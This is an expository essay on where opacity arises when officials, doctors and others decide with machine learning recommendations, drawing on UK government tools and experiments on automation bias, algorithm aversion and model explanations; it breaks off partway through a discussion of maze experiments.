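# Where opacity arises when people decide with machine learning recommendations

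## The steps of an assisted decision and where understanding can be lost

Many organisations use machine learning to advise the people who make decisions about others. A model estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a patient to suffer a cardiac arrest or a benefit claim to be fraudulent, and a judge, doctor or official then decides what to do. The model's output, whether a score, a flag, a category or a proposed action, is a recommendation. A decision that departs from it is an override. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count such assisted decisions as automated decision-making even though a person makes the final decision. They describe automated decision-making as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues after the decision, through audits and disclosures.

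An assisted decision is opaque when someone with a stake in it cannot find out why it came out as it did. A claimant may want to know what to correct before applying again, while a supervisor may want to know whether officers treat similar cases alike. An English court reviewing a public body's decision mostly examines whether the official followed a proper process by considering everything relevant, ignoring everything irrelevant and getting the facts right. Cobbe and colleagues point out that English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so the court depends heavily on whatever records the body kept.

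### From past cases to a recorded reason

A system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) illustrates the steps. People who claim Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It published an official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025.

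Before any model exists, people define the problem, select past cases and decide what counts as the right answer in each. Developers then run a learning procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit those answers. The DWP's developers used characteristics of earlier claims and the outcomes of earlier advances. If those outcomes were refusals by earlier staff, the model learned to imitate those staff, including their mistakes, and a court that examined only the finished model could miss this. Claimants cannot check whether this happened, because the department withholds its description of the development data under a law enforcement exemption. When an organisation buys its model, its own supervisors may know no more than the public does. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not learn how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the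 system was an outside supplier's protected intellectual property.

When a new request arrives, the model takes in live claim data and returns a probability of fraud. A claimant could fail to learn which details of the claim raised that probability. The decision also depends on the threshold someone chooses, above which a request counts as high risk, and many organisations add fixed rules of their own. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists guard rails, black lists and white lists among the things that come between a prediction and an action. An accurate explanation of the score would leave all of this out. A claimant might learn exactly why a request scored 0.62, but not that it counted as high risk only because managers had lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 the week before.

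Next, the case appears on a screen, which may or may not show that a model was involved. DWP employees who review advances see no risk score, and nobody tells them that a model generated the referral. The department also mixes in referrals from a control group so that staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. A second tool searches the messages that claimants write to their case managers for signs of urgent risk. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), that tool multiplies words and phrases by weights, and a message that passes the threshold receives an "urgent" flag which, unlike the advance referrals, is visibly marked as the model's.

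Hiding the model's role protects against automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. But employees who decline an advance then do not know that a model picked out the request, so they cannot tell the claimant. A reviewer who sees a marked flag can report it, but may also defer to it.

The employee then weighs the case, using what the DWP calls all available and relevant information. This step is usually the least documented. A supervisor can see that one officer approved and another declined, but may be unable to tell whether the difference came from the cases or the officers. The officer may write down a reason, but it need not match what caused the decision, and scholars disagree about how opaque human judgement is. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records must capture what staff actually did, because daily practice tends to drift from the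 manual.

A claimant who loses can appeal. The DWP handles these appeals in the standard way, with no separate process for the model, reasoning that a human made every payment decision. A human did make those decisions, but whoever hears the appeal may see only an official's refusal and have no reason to ask how the request reached that official.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Much of the literature starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state conceals how its system works. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is the complexity of the model, because machine learning optimises over a very large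 number of dimensions at once, which human reasoning does not do.

When opacity comes from a lack of knowledge, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests education and independent experts who advise the people affected. When it comes from complexity, the paper suggests models that humans can interpret, though these may be less accurate. These causes can overlap, because opacity depends on the observer as well as the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a person may be able to understand a system in principle but fail in practice, because it has too many nodes and weights for anyone to go through.

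Organisations usually defend secrecy by pointing to trade secrets or to the danger that applicants will "game" a system whose workings they know. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that secrecy can also hide bias, inefficiency or self-interest, so nobody should accept these defences at face value. They also think commentators overstate technical opacity, because the owner of even an inscrutable model can disclose its error rates, the main features of its training data and its key design choices. This seems right, though error rates help a regulator more than they help an applicant who wants to know why her case went badly.

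All three of Burrell's forms of opacity concern the model. The algorithm may be secret, readers may lack the training to follow it, or it may be too complex even for trained readers. Cobbe and colleagues note that Burrell "refers primarily to model opacity", although they think her categories can be extended to the surrounding process. Even then, the categories do not fit well when an officer overturns a flag for a sensible reason but tells nobody, which is common.

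### Model, judgement and organisation

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, describe an assisted decision as the work of two players. The machine observes information *x* and issues a recommendation *r* = *f*(*x*). The human sees *r* and private information *z*, such as a conversation with the patient or a defendant's manner in court, and chooses an action *a* = *g*(*r*, *z*). The whole decision is therefore *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*).

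Model opacity is ignorance of *f*, how the model got from its inputs to its output. Judgement opacity is ignorance of *g*, how the person weighed that output against everything else. Organisational opacity comes from how an organisation divides, records and discloses its work, regardless of the model or the person. One team may understand *f* and another *g* without sharing what they know. The organisation may have kept no record of *r* or *z*, or it may hold a complete file and refuse to show it.

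Some of this opacity is intentional. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow" opacity for cases that come down to power, where an institution could find out the reasons but tells people only that the system has decided. Cobbe and colleagues coin "unwitting opacity" for oversights, where nobody realises that organisational facts are worth recording. The deliberate secrecy Burrell describes also belongs here. It hides the model, but it results from a choice about disclosure, so a simpler model would not remove it.

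Opacity can arise without a complex model. Staff at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, use a tool that recommends which immigration cases to consider next. The tool applies fixed business rules and was not trained on data, and staff accept or reject each recommendation. In October 2023 a member of the public asked for the training materials and the data protection assessment, and eventually received redacted copies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, upheld the redactions in its *Decision notice* (2024), accepting that the missing details would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. The Home Office had also argued that staff consider the same factors whether they use the tool or work by hand. The secrecy therefore extends to the criteria that staff apply, and an affected migrant can inspect neither *f* nor *g*,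 however simple both may be.

Opacity can also arise between the human and the machine. Bordt and von Luxburg assume that both have the same goal and ask how much they lose, over *T* decisions, compared with the best pair of strategies open to them. The machine has *N*₁ possible ways of advising, the human has *N*₂ ways of responding, and there are *K* possible actions. If both see the same information and know each other's options, they can keep the expected loss to √(2*TK* ln(*N*₁*N*₂)). With either private information or opacity, the worst-case loss is at least of order √(*TN*₁). If *N*₂ is 1 and *N*₁ rises from 100 to 10,000, the first expression grows by about 40 per cent and the second grows tenfold. The worst-case loss grows faster because the machine never finds out what the human would have done with a different recommendation. The theorem does not measure the loss in any real office,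 but it shows that a shared goal is not enough to guarantee the smaller loss.

### An invented example with 200 flags

In an invented example, a city council gives housing grants and uses a published points rule to screen applications for error. The rule assigns a set number of points for a missing document and for a recent change of address, and flags anyone whose total exceeds a fixed limit. In one month it flags 200 applicants. Officers review every flag, overturning 60 and upholding 140, an override rate of 30 per cent.

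An outsider who knows the rule and nothing about the officers can explain every flag but cannot predict which ones the officers will uphold. The outsider's best strategy is to guess "upheld" every time, which is right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70 per cent. Although the model is not opaque, the outsider does not know why the officers removed the other 60 people's flags.

Now suppose that the officers follow a written override policy, such as overturning a flag when a landlord has confirmed the applicant's address in writing. An outsider who has the policy and the relevant facts of each file can predict the officers' decisions. The outsider would correctly predict 54 of the 60 overturned flags, and would wrongly predict an overturn for 4 of the 140 flags that officers upheld.

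| | Policy predicts "overturned" | Policy predicts "upheld" |
|---|---|---|
| Officers overturned the flag | 54 | 6 |
| Officers upheld the flag | 4 | 136 |

The outsider is now right in 54 + 136 = 190 of 200 cases, or 95 per cent. Judgement opacity has shrunk, although the model is unchanged and the officers still overturn 30 per cent of its flags.

If the council keeps the policy in an internal manual and refuses to release it, the outsider drops back to 70 per cent while a supervisor with the manual stays at 95. The officers still decide in the same way, so the outsider's remaining ignorance is organisational. From outside, this looks the same as if the officers had no policy and went by instinct, or even overturned three flags in ten at random. The remedies differ because the council can publish the manual in the first case, but has no policy to publish in the other two.

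### Predicting a decision and knowing its reasons

Suppose the officers and their written policy stay the same, but a neural network replaces the points rule and happens to flag the same 200 people. Once the flags are known, the outsider's predictions are still right for 190 of the 200. But nobody can now explain why the network flagged those people. Under the old rule, an applicant who asked could learn that a missing document and a change of address had taken her over the limit. Under the network, she can learn that the system flagged her and that the officers' reason was the lack of a landlord's letter on file, but not why the system flagged her.

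Decisions can also be explainable but hard to predict. If officers had no general policy but wrote a full and honest account of each decision, every applicant could find out why her own case ended as it did, yet an outsider might predict the next decision with no more than 70 per cent accuracy. A pattern that predicts decisions well also need not be a reason for them. If one branch office overturned nearly all of its flags, knowing the branch would greatly help an outsider predict its decisions but would not explain why officers made them.

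The override rate stayed at 30 per cent through all of these variations, so an observer can learn little from it alone. Very low rates are also ambiguous, because they can result from careful review of an accurate model or from officers approving whatever appears on the screen. Even when officers agree with the model, it may not have influenced them. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), a machine learning specialist at a national justice ministry remarked that a system tied to professional judgement may be used only "when it aligns with the intuition of the user". *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that anyone checking human supervision look at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and a sample of actual cases alongside the rates, because a high correction rate does not necessarily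 mean good oversight.

Referral and refusal rates can show a disparity without showing its cause. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses payment, so it judges the model by whether staff agree with it. Employees do not know which referrals came from the model, so deference is unlikely to inflate the score, but an error that staff and model share would still count as a success. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, and staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group once referred. The department took this as a sign that the model was working less well than expected for some ages and decided to retrain it. That may well be right, but the same numbers would appear if staff were more lenient towards older claimants. Only the reasons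 in individual cases could show which explanation is correct.

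## Flight simulator experiments and the discovery of automation bias

Psychologists began to study how people use automated advice well before benefit offices and courts used machine learning. Much of the early research concerned aircraft, where computers had taken over route planning, navigation and fault detection. The industry expected this automation to reduce human error. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied whether these aids also cause errors. In their best-known experiment, every participant had instruments that showed whether the aid was right, so an inscrutable model could not explain participants' errors.

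### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another whenever one of four gauges entered a red zone. If three gauges went red at once, they had to press reset. An unattended gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

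Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid might miss events or recommend the wrong response, but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the eight trials, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and recommended the wrong response to six.

The silent events tested for omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing, since even a wrong button press showed that the student had noticed it. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The wrong directives tested for commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts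 it. Students followed 65 per cent of these directives. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
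| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it. The abstract stresses that students without the aid did better, but that was true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those twelve events and about eleven more on the other 88. Even so, they were poor at checking the aid. It was right on 88 events, and they were right on 88.67 on average. They caught between five and six of its twelve errors, but failed to respond properly to about five of its correct prompts, which nearly cancelled the gain.

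Excessive trust in the aid does not explain this. The students thought that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. Yet they still followed about two in three of its wrong directives. Knowing how the aid worked would not have helped them much either, because they could already check whether a gauge was in the red by looking at it.

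### Pilots who remembered evidence that was not there

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, is a parallel study of airline pilots, who might take more care than students flying for course credit with little at stake. The pilots were accustomed to computerised cockpits and flew simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Aviation Today (2000) describes pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

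In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that, when describing how they had decided, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot might sincerely but wrongly report having confirmed the fire from another instrument, and an investigator without the simulator's log would have no reason to doubt it.

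These false memories contribute to opacity because they distort the stated reason, the account a person gives of their own decision. An outsider who asks why the engine is off will hear about several pieces of evidence, when there was only one. The judgement is also opaque to the pilot, who does not know how much weight the alert carried. An official who upholds a fraud flag could make the same mistake when writing the case file, and a supervisor would then read what looked like an independent assessment.

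The pilots had no comparison group flying without the alerting system. *Aviation Today* reports another experiment that compared two kinds of equipment: 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed faults automatically. Professional experience therefore does not seem to remove the effect, although *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found fewer errors among students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the aid.

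### How the errors come about

Several mechanisms may contribute to a single error. Suppose a participant is following the moving target when the aid indicates that a gauge is in the red. To check, she has to look away from the target and find the gauge. The aid has usually been right, so pressing the button at once saves effort at little risk. Skitka and her co-authors thought that people generally choose whatever takes the least mental effort. But the saving did not show up elsewhere, since students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it and reported trying just as hard.

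If she has doubts, she may set them aside because she thinks the computer knows better. People tend to obey authorities, and Aviation Today suggests that they may treat a computer as one. In the student experiment, those who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). The aid did make them more accurate on the task as a whole, so it would be hard to talk them out of this belief.

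She may also feel that watching the gauges is partly the aid's job. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Students who thought the aid let them shift responsibility to it tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Skitka asked about responsibility after the flights, so students who had followed the aid may have been explaining their own behaviour.

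*Redundant Automation Monitoring* tested shared responsibility more directly, though with a human partner. Participants monitored an automated system alone or in pairs. Those in pairs who expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than an organisation expects. Skitka also compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone on the flight task, and the pairs were no better at catching events that the aid had missed.

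Finally, the participant may look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. Skitka distinguished people who act before seeking other information, which she called a "short-circuited analysis", from people who notice contrary information but discount it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both kinds of error through attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from what the automation handles. The habit strengthens each time nothing goes wrong, until they miss a failure. In some experiments they reviewed, participants followed a wrong automated diagnosis even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them.

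This last mechanism limits what an organisation can learn from its records. A computer log can show that an official opened every document in a file before upholding a flag, but not whether the official took in the document that contradicted the flag.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling all such errors "over-reliance", because the word implies a single fault of character or training when the errors have diverse causes. The flight task supports their objection. The aid announced 94 of 100 events, so its silence was fairly good evidence that nothing needed attention, and a busy student had some reason to concentrate on the target. Some omission errors may therefore result from dividing attention sensibly. This defence is weaker for commission errors, since each announcement identified the exact gauge to check.

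### The same errors with machine learning in medicine

The experimenters scheduled the flight aid's failures, but medical research offers evidence about real decision support, including systems that learn from data. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the range for negative consultations in that review as 6 to 11 per cent.

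They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent, which they credit to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would misjudge 20 cases in 100, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 25.

Radiologists showed a much larger effect in an earlier experiment, reported by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category in 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for moderately experienced readers, and 82 and 46 per cent for very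 experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues invented the AI's suggestions, so its mistakes may not have been the kind a real model makes. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model because they wanted to see how people react to realistic inaccuracies. They first described their experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the model's predictions on screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

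A genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant switched to the model's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are 7 per cent of all assisted estimates, but a larger share of the estimates for which the model was wrong.

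The model still made the participants more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. A hospital that measured only average error would see an improvement, even though more of the 67 times participants switched sides were harmful than helpful.

Harmful changes occurred 19 times in each condition, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. But the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it, and participants gave the model's prediction more weight when they were short of time. With so few cases, the difference in average error is suggestive at best.

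It is also uncertain how many of the 38 changes the model caused. Participants always worked alone in the first round and with the model in the second, and no comparison group repeated the task without help. A pathologist who estimated 24 per cent in one session might have estimated 27 per cent two weeks later without the model. The experiment is stronger evidence that participants' estimates moved towards the model's across all the images, even when the model was inaccurate.

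The participants also had model explanations on the screen, which showed the cells the model had detected and example images to illustrate its reasoning. Harmful changes occurred despite these explanations, though they may still have helped, since nobody tested the same model without them.

### People who reject algorithms

Other experiments found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

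Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore then published *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), which found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*), where *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20, hears 40 and answers 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 in the experiments by Logg and her co-authors, compared with about 0.3 in research on advice generally.

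These results can be reconciled partly because the experiments set different tasks. Dietvorst and his co-authors asked people to hand over the whole task, after some of them had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and her co-authors let people combine advice with their own estimate, usually without learning how accurate the advice was. Expertise also made a difference, as professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

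Giving a model's estimate a high weight can also be reasonable. The average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either, which implies a weight of 0.5 for each. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.44 in their final answers and their own first estimate a weight of 0.55. They call this moderate anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown, but much of it may have been sensible because the model improved average accuracy.

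### Greek teachers and a mark of five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the effect of advice from the effect of saying it came from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Each teacher saw an exercise with either four correct answers, so that the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh, or only one, so that the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

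When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI gave marks that were 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the gap, an increase of 22 per cent. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41 points). A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

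A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, then, teachers corrected about half of the error regardless of who had supposedly made it, and the AI label accounted for a fairly small part of the remaining error. Like the flight gauges, the checklist gave them the information they needed. Much of the apparent deference to machines may be a tendency to stay close to any number already on the page.

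It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect. But they report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

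### How one person can rely too much and too little

Like the students in the flight simulator, the Greek teachers had a fairly low opinion of the machine and still let its errors stand. People's general opinion of an algorithm, or whether they would choose to use one, may therefore be a poor guide to what they do with a particular recommendation.

People can also misjudge how a recommendation relates to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of their own information. For example, a radiologist might start from even odds, see a shadow on an X-ray and conclude that disease is 80 per cent likely. The AI's prediction is also 80 per cent. If the two estimates were independent, their odds of 4 to 1 would multiply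 to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both depend entirely on the same shadow, the probability should stay at 80 per cent. A radiologist who wrongly treats them as independent will be too confident when the AI agrees, and can still give it too little weight when it disagrees.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Yet the same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. These findings may explain much of the conflict between the earlier results. People who have already formed a view defend it against the machine's advice, while people who have not yet looked may accept the advice without looking for themselves. To test this, researchers would need to vary whether people judge first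 and how hard it is to check, while keeping the advice the same. They would also need a group that repeats the task without advice, which the pathology experiment lacked.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur together without any change in attitude. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and officials follow it in 80 of the 100 but cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. On average they will accept 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and reject 18 of the 90 right ones. A researcher who counts the 8 will report automation bias, while one who counts the 18 will report algorithm aversion. If a manager tells the officials to be more sceptical and they follow the aid only half the time, they will on average accept 5 wrong recommendations and reject 45 right ones. To reduce both kinds of error, they need to have and use some way of telling which recommendations are wrong.

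## An apartment price experiment that showed people the whole model

People might tell good recommendations from bad ones more easily if they could see how the model produced them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They gave people the same predictions and varied only how much of the model each person could see. If model opacity were the main cause of bad assisted decisions, people who saw the whole model should have made better decisions.

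### The same predictions presented in four ways

The researchers used apartments sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side and a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The simpler version had two features:

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Another version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices, and their rounded predictions agreed on almost every apartment in the experiment. Half of the people using each version could see its coefficients, while the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

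About 250 people, hired online, worked with each of the four presentations, and another 252 had no model. After ten practice apartments, they priced twelve more. For each one, participants with a model guessed what it would predict (*g*), then saw its prediction (*m*) and gave their own estimate of the price (*e*). |*m* − *g*| measures how well a participant could simulate the model, and |*m* − *e*| measures how far the participant departed from it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than people, so a small departure was good. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high, so a large departure was good.

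Seeing the coefficients helped people understand the model. Those who saw the simpler version's two coefficients guessed its predictions better than any other group. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its coefficients hidden. On average, both groups would have done better if they had copied the model exactly.

Participants who could see the coefficients did worse on the final apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment because neither version of the model considered whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the number of bedrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, and participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated figure than those who could not. The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and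 two bathrooms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model there, but those who saw the coefficients ended up further from the actual sale price. People with no model came closer to the sale price than people who had one.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results. In both experiments, among people with a model, those who saw all eight coefficients made the least accurate predictions on ordinary apartments.

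### How visible coefficients could hide a mistake

The coefficients contained a strong clue to the mistake. At $1,000 per square foot, a third bathroom adds as much to the predicted price as 350 square feet of floor space, which makes little sense in a one-bedroom apartment. But participants could use this clue only if they noticed the third bathroom, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen made that less likely.

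The researchers also suspected anchoring, because participants estimated the price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who knew the coefficients had guessed the inflated prediction fairly well, so they saw two high numbers, their guess and the prediction itself. People who did not know the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed its prediction too low. That low guess may then have pulled their own estimates in the right direction.

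Two more experiments helped separate these explanations. In one, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and saw their earlier estimates when they revised them. Those who could see the coefficients were now no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the other, with 800 people, the researchers removed the guessing step and those who could see the coefficients again did worse, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of these participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference among them. This supports the idea that the coefficients distracted people, although some difference may have remained for the strangest apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (*p* = 0.10).

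The coefficients were very useful to the researchers, who could see from the $350,000 figure what kind of apartment the model would misprice. An auditor looking for a model's weaknesses could use coefficients in the same way. But removing the model opacity did not help people who had to price one apartment after another.

### Explanations that increased agreement with wrong advice

Earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in many of them the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore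 chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each condition.

All assisted participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words for a review or a short expert-written argument for an LSAT question. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made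 people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were a partial exception, since people did about 5 per cent better with the explanation when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less. They also showed people arguments for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence advice less often but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not help them find the right one.

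Believing that an explanation is available can be enough to increase people's reliance on an algorithm. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that this belief alone made people feel they understood the algorithm better. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and found that the illusion of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A legal right to an explanation might have the same effect on people who never use it.

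Explanations can also reassure professionals by matching what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at six job centres in a European country. Counsellors saw an algorithm's rating of each new jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and could keep or override it. At three centres they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating. These counsellors became relatively more confident in their final rating when the features matched what they thought caused unemployment.

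A counsellor who reads that a jobseeker's age raised the rating learns something about the algorithm, but may take it as independent evidence that age keeps people out of work. Each group had only three centres, so other differences between the centres could have contributed to the result, though Wan and colleagues think this highly unlikely. The result concerns confidence, so it does not show that the counsellors' ratings became less accurate.

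### Mazes in which a wrong path crosses a wall

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often without realising it. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many will accept the recommendation without checking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall.

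In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes 50 squares wide, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. Other participants received the same path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.

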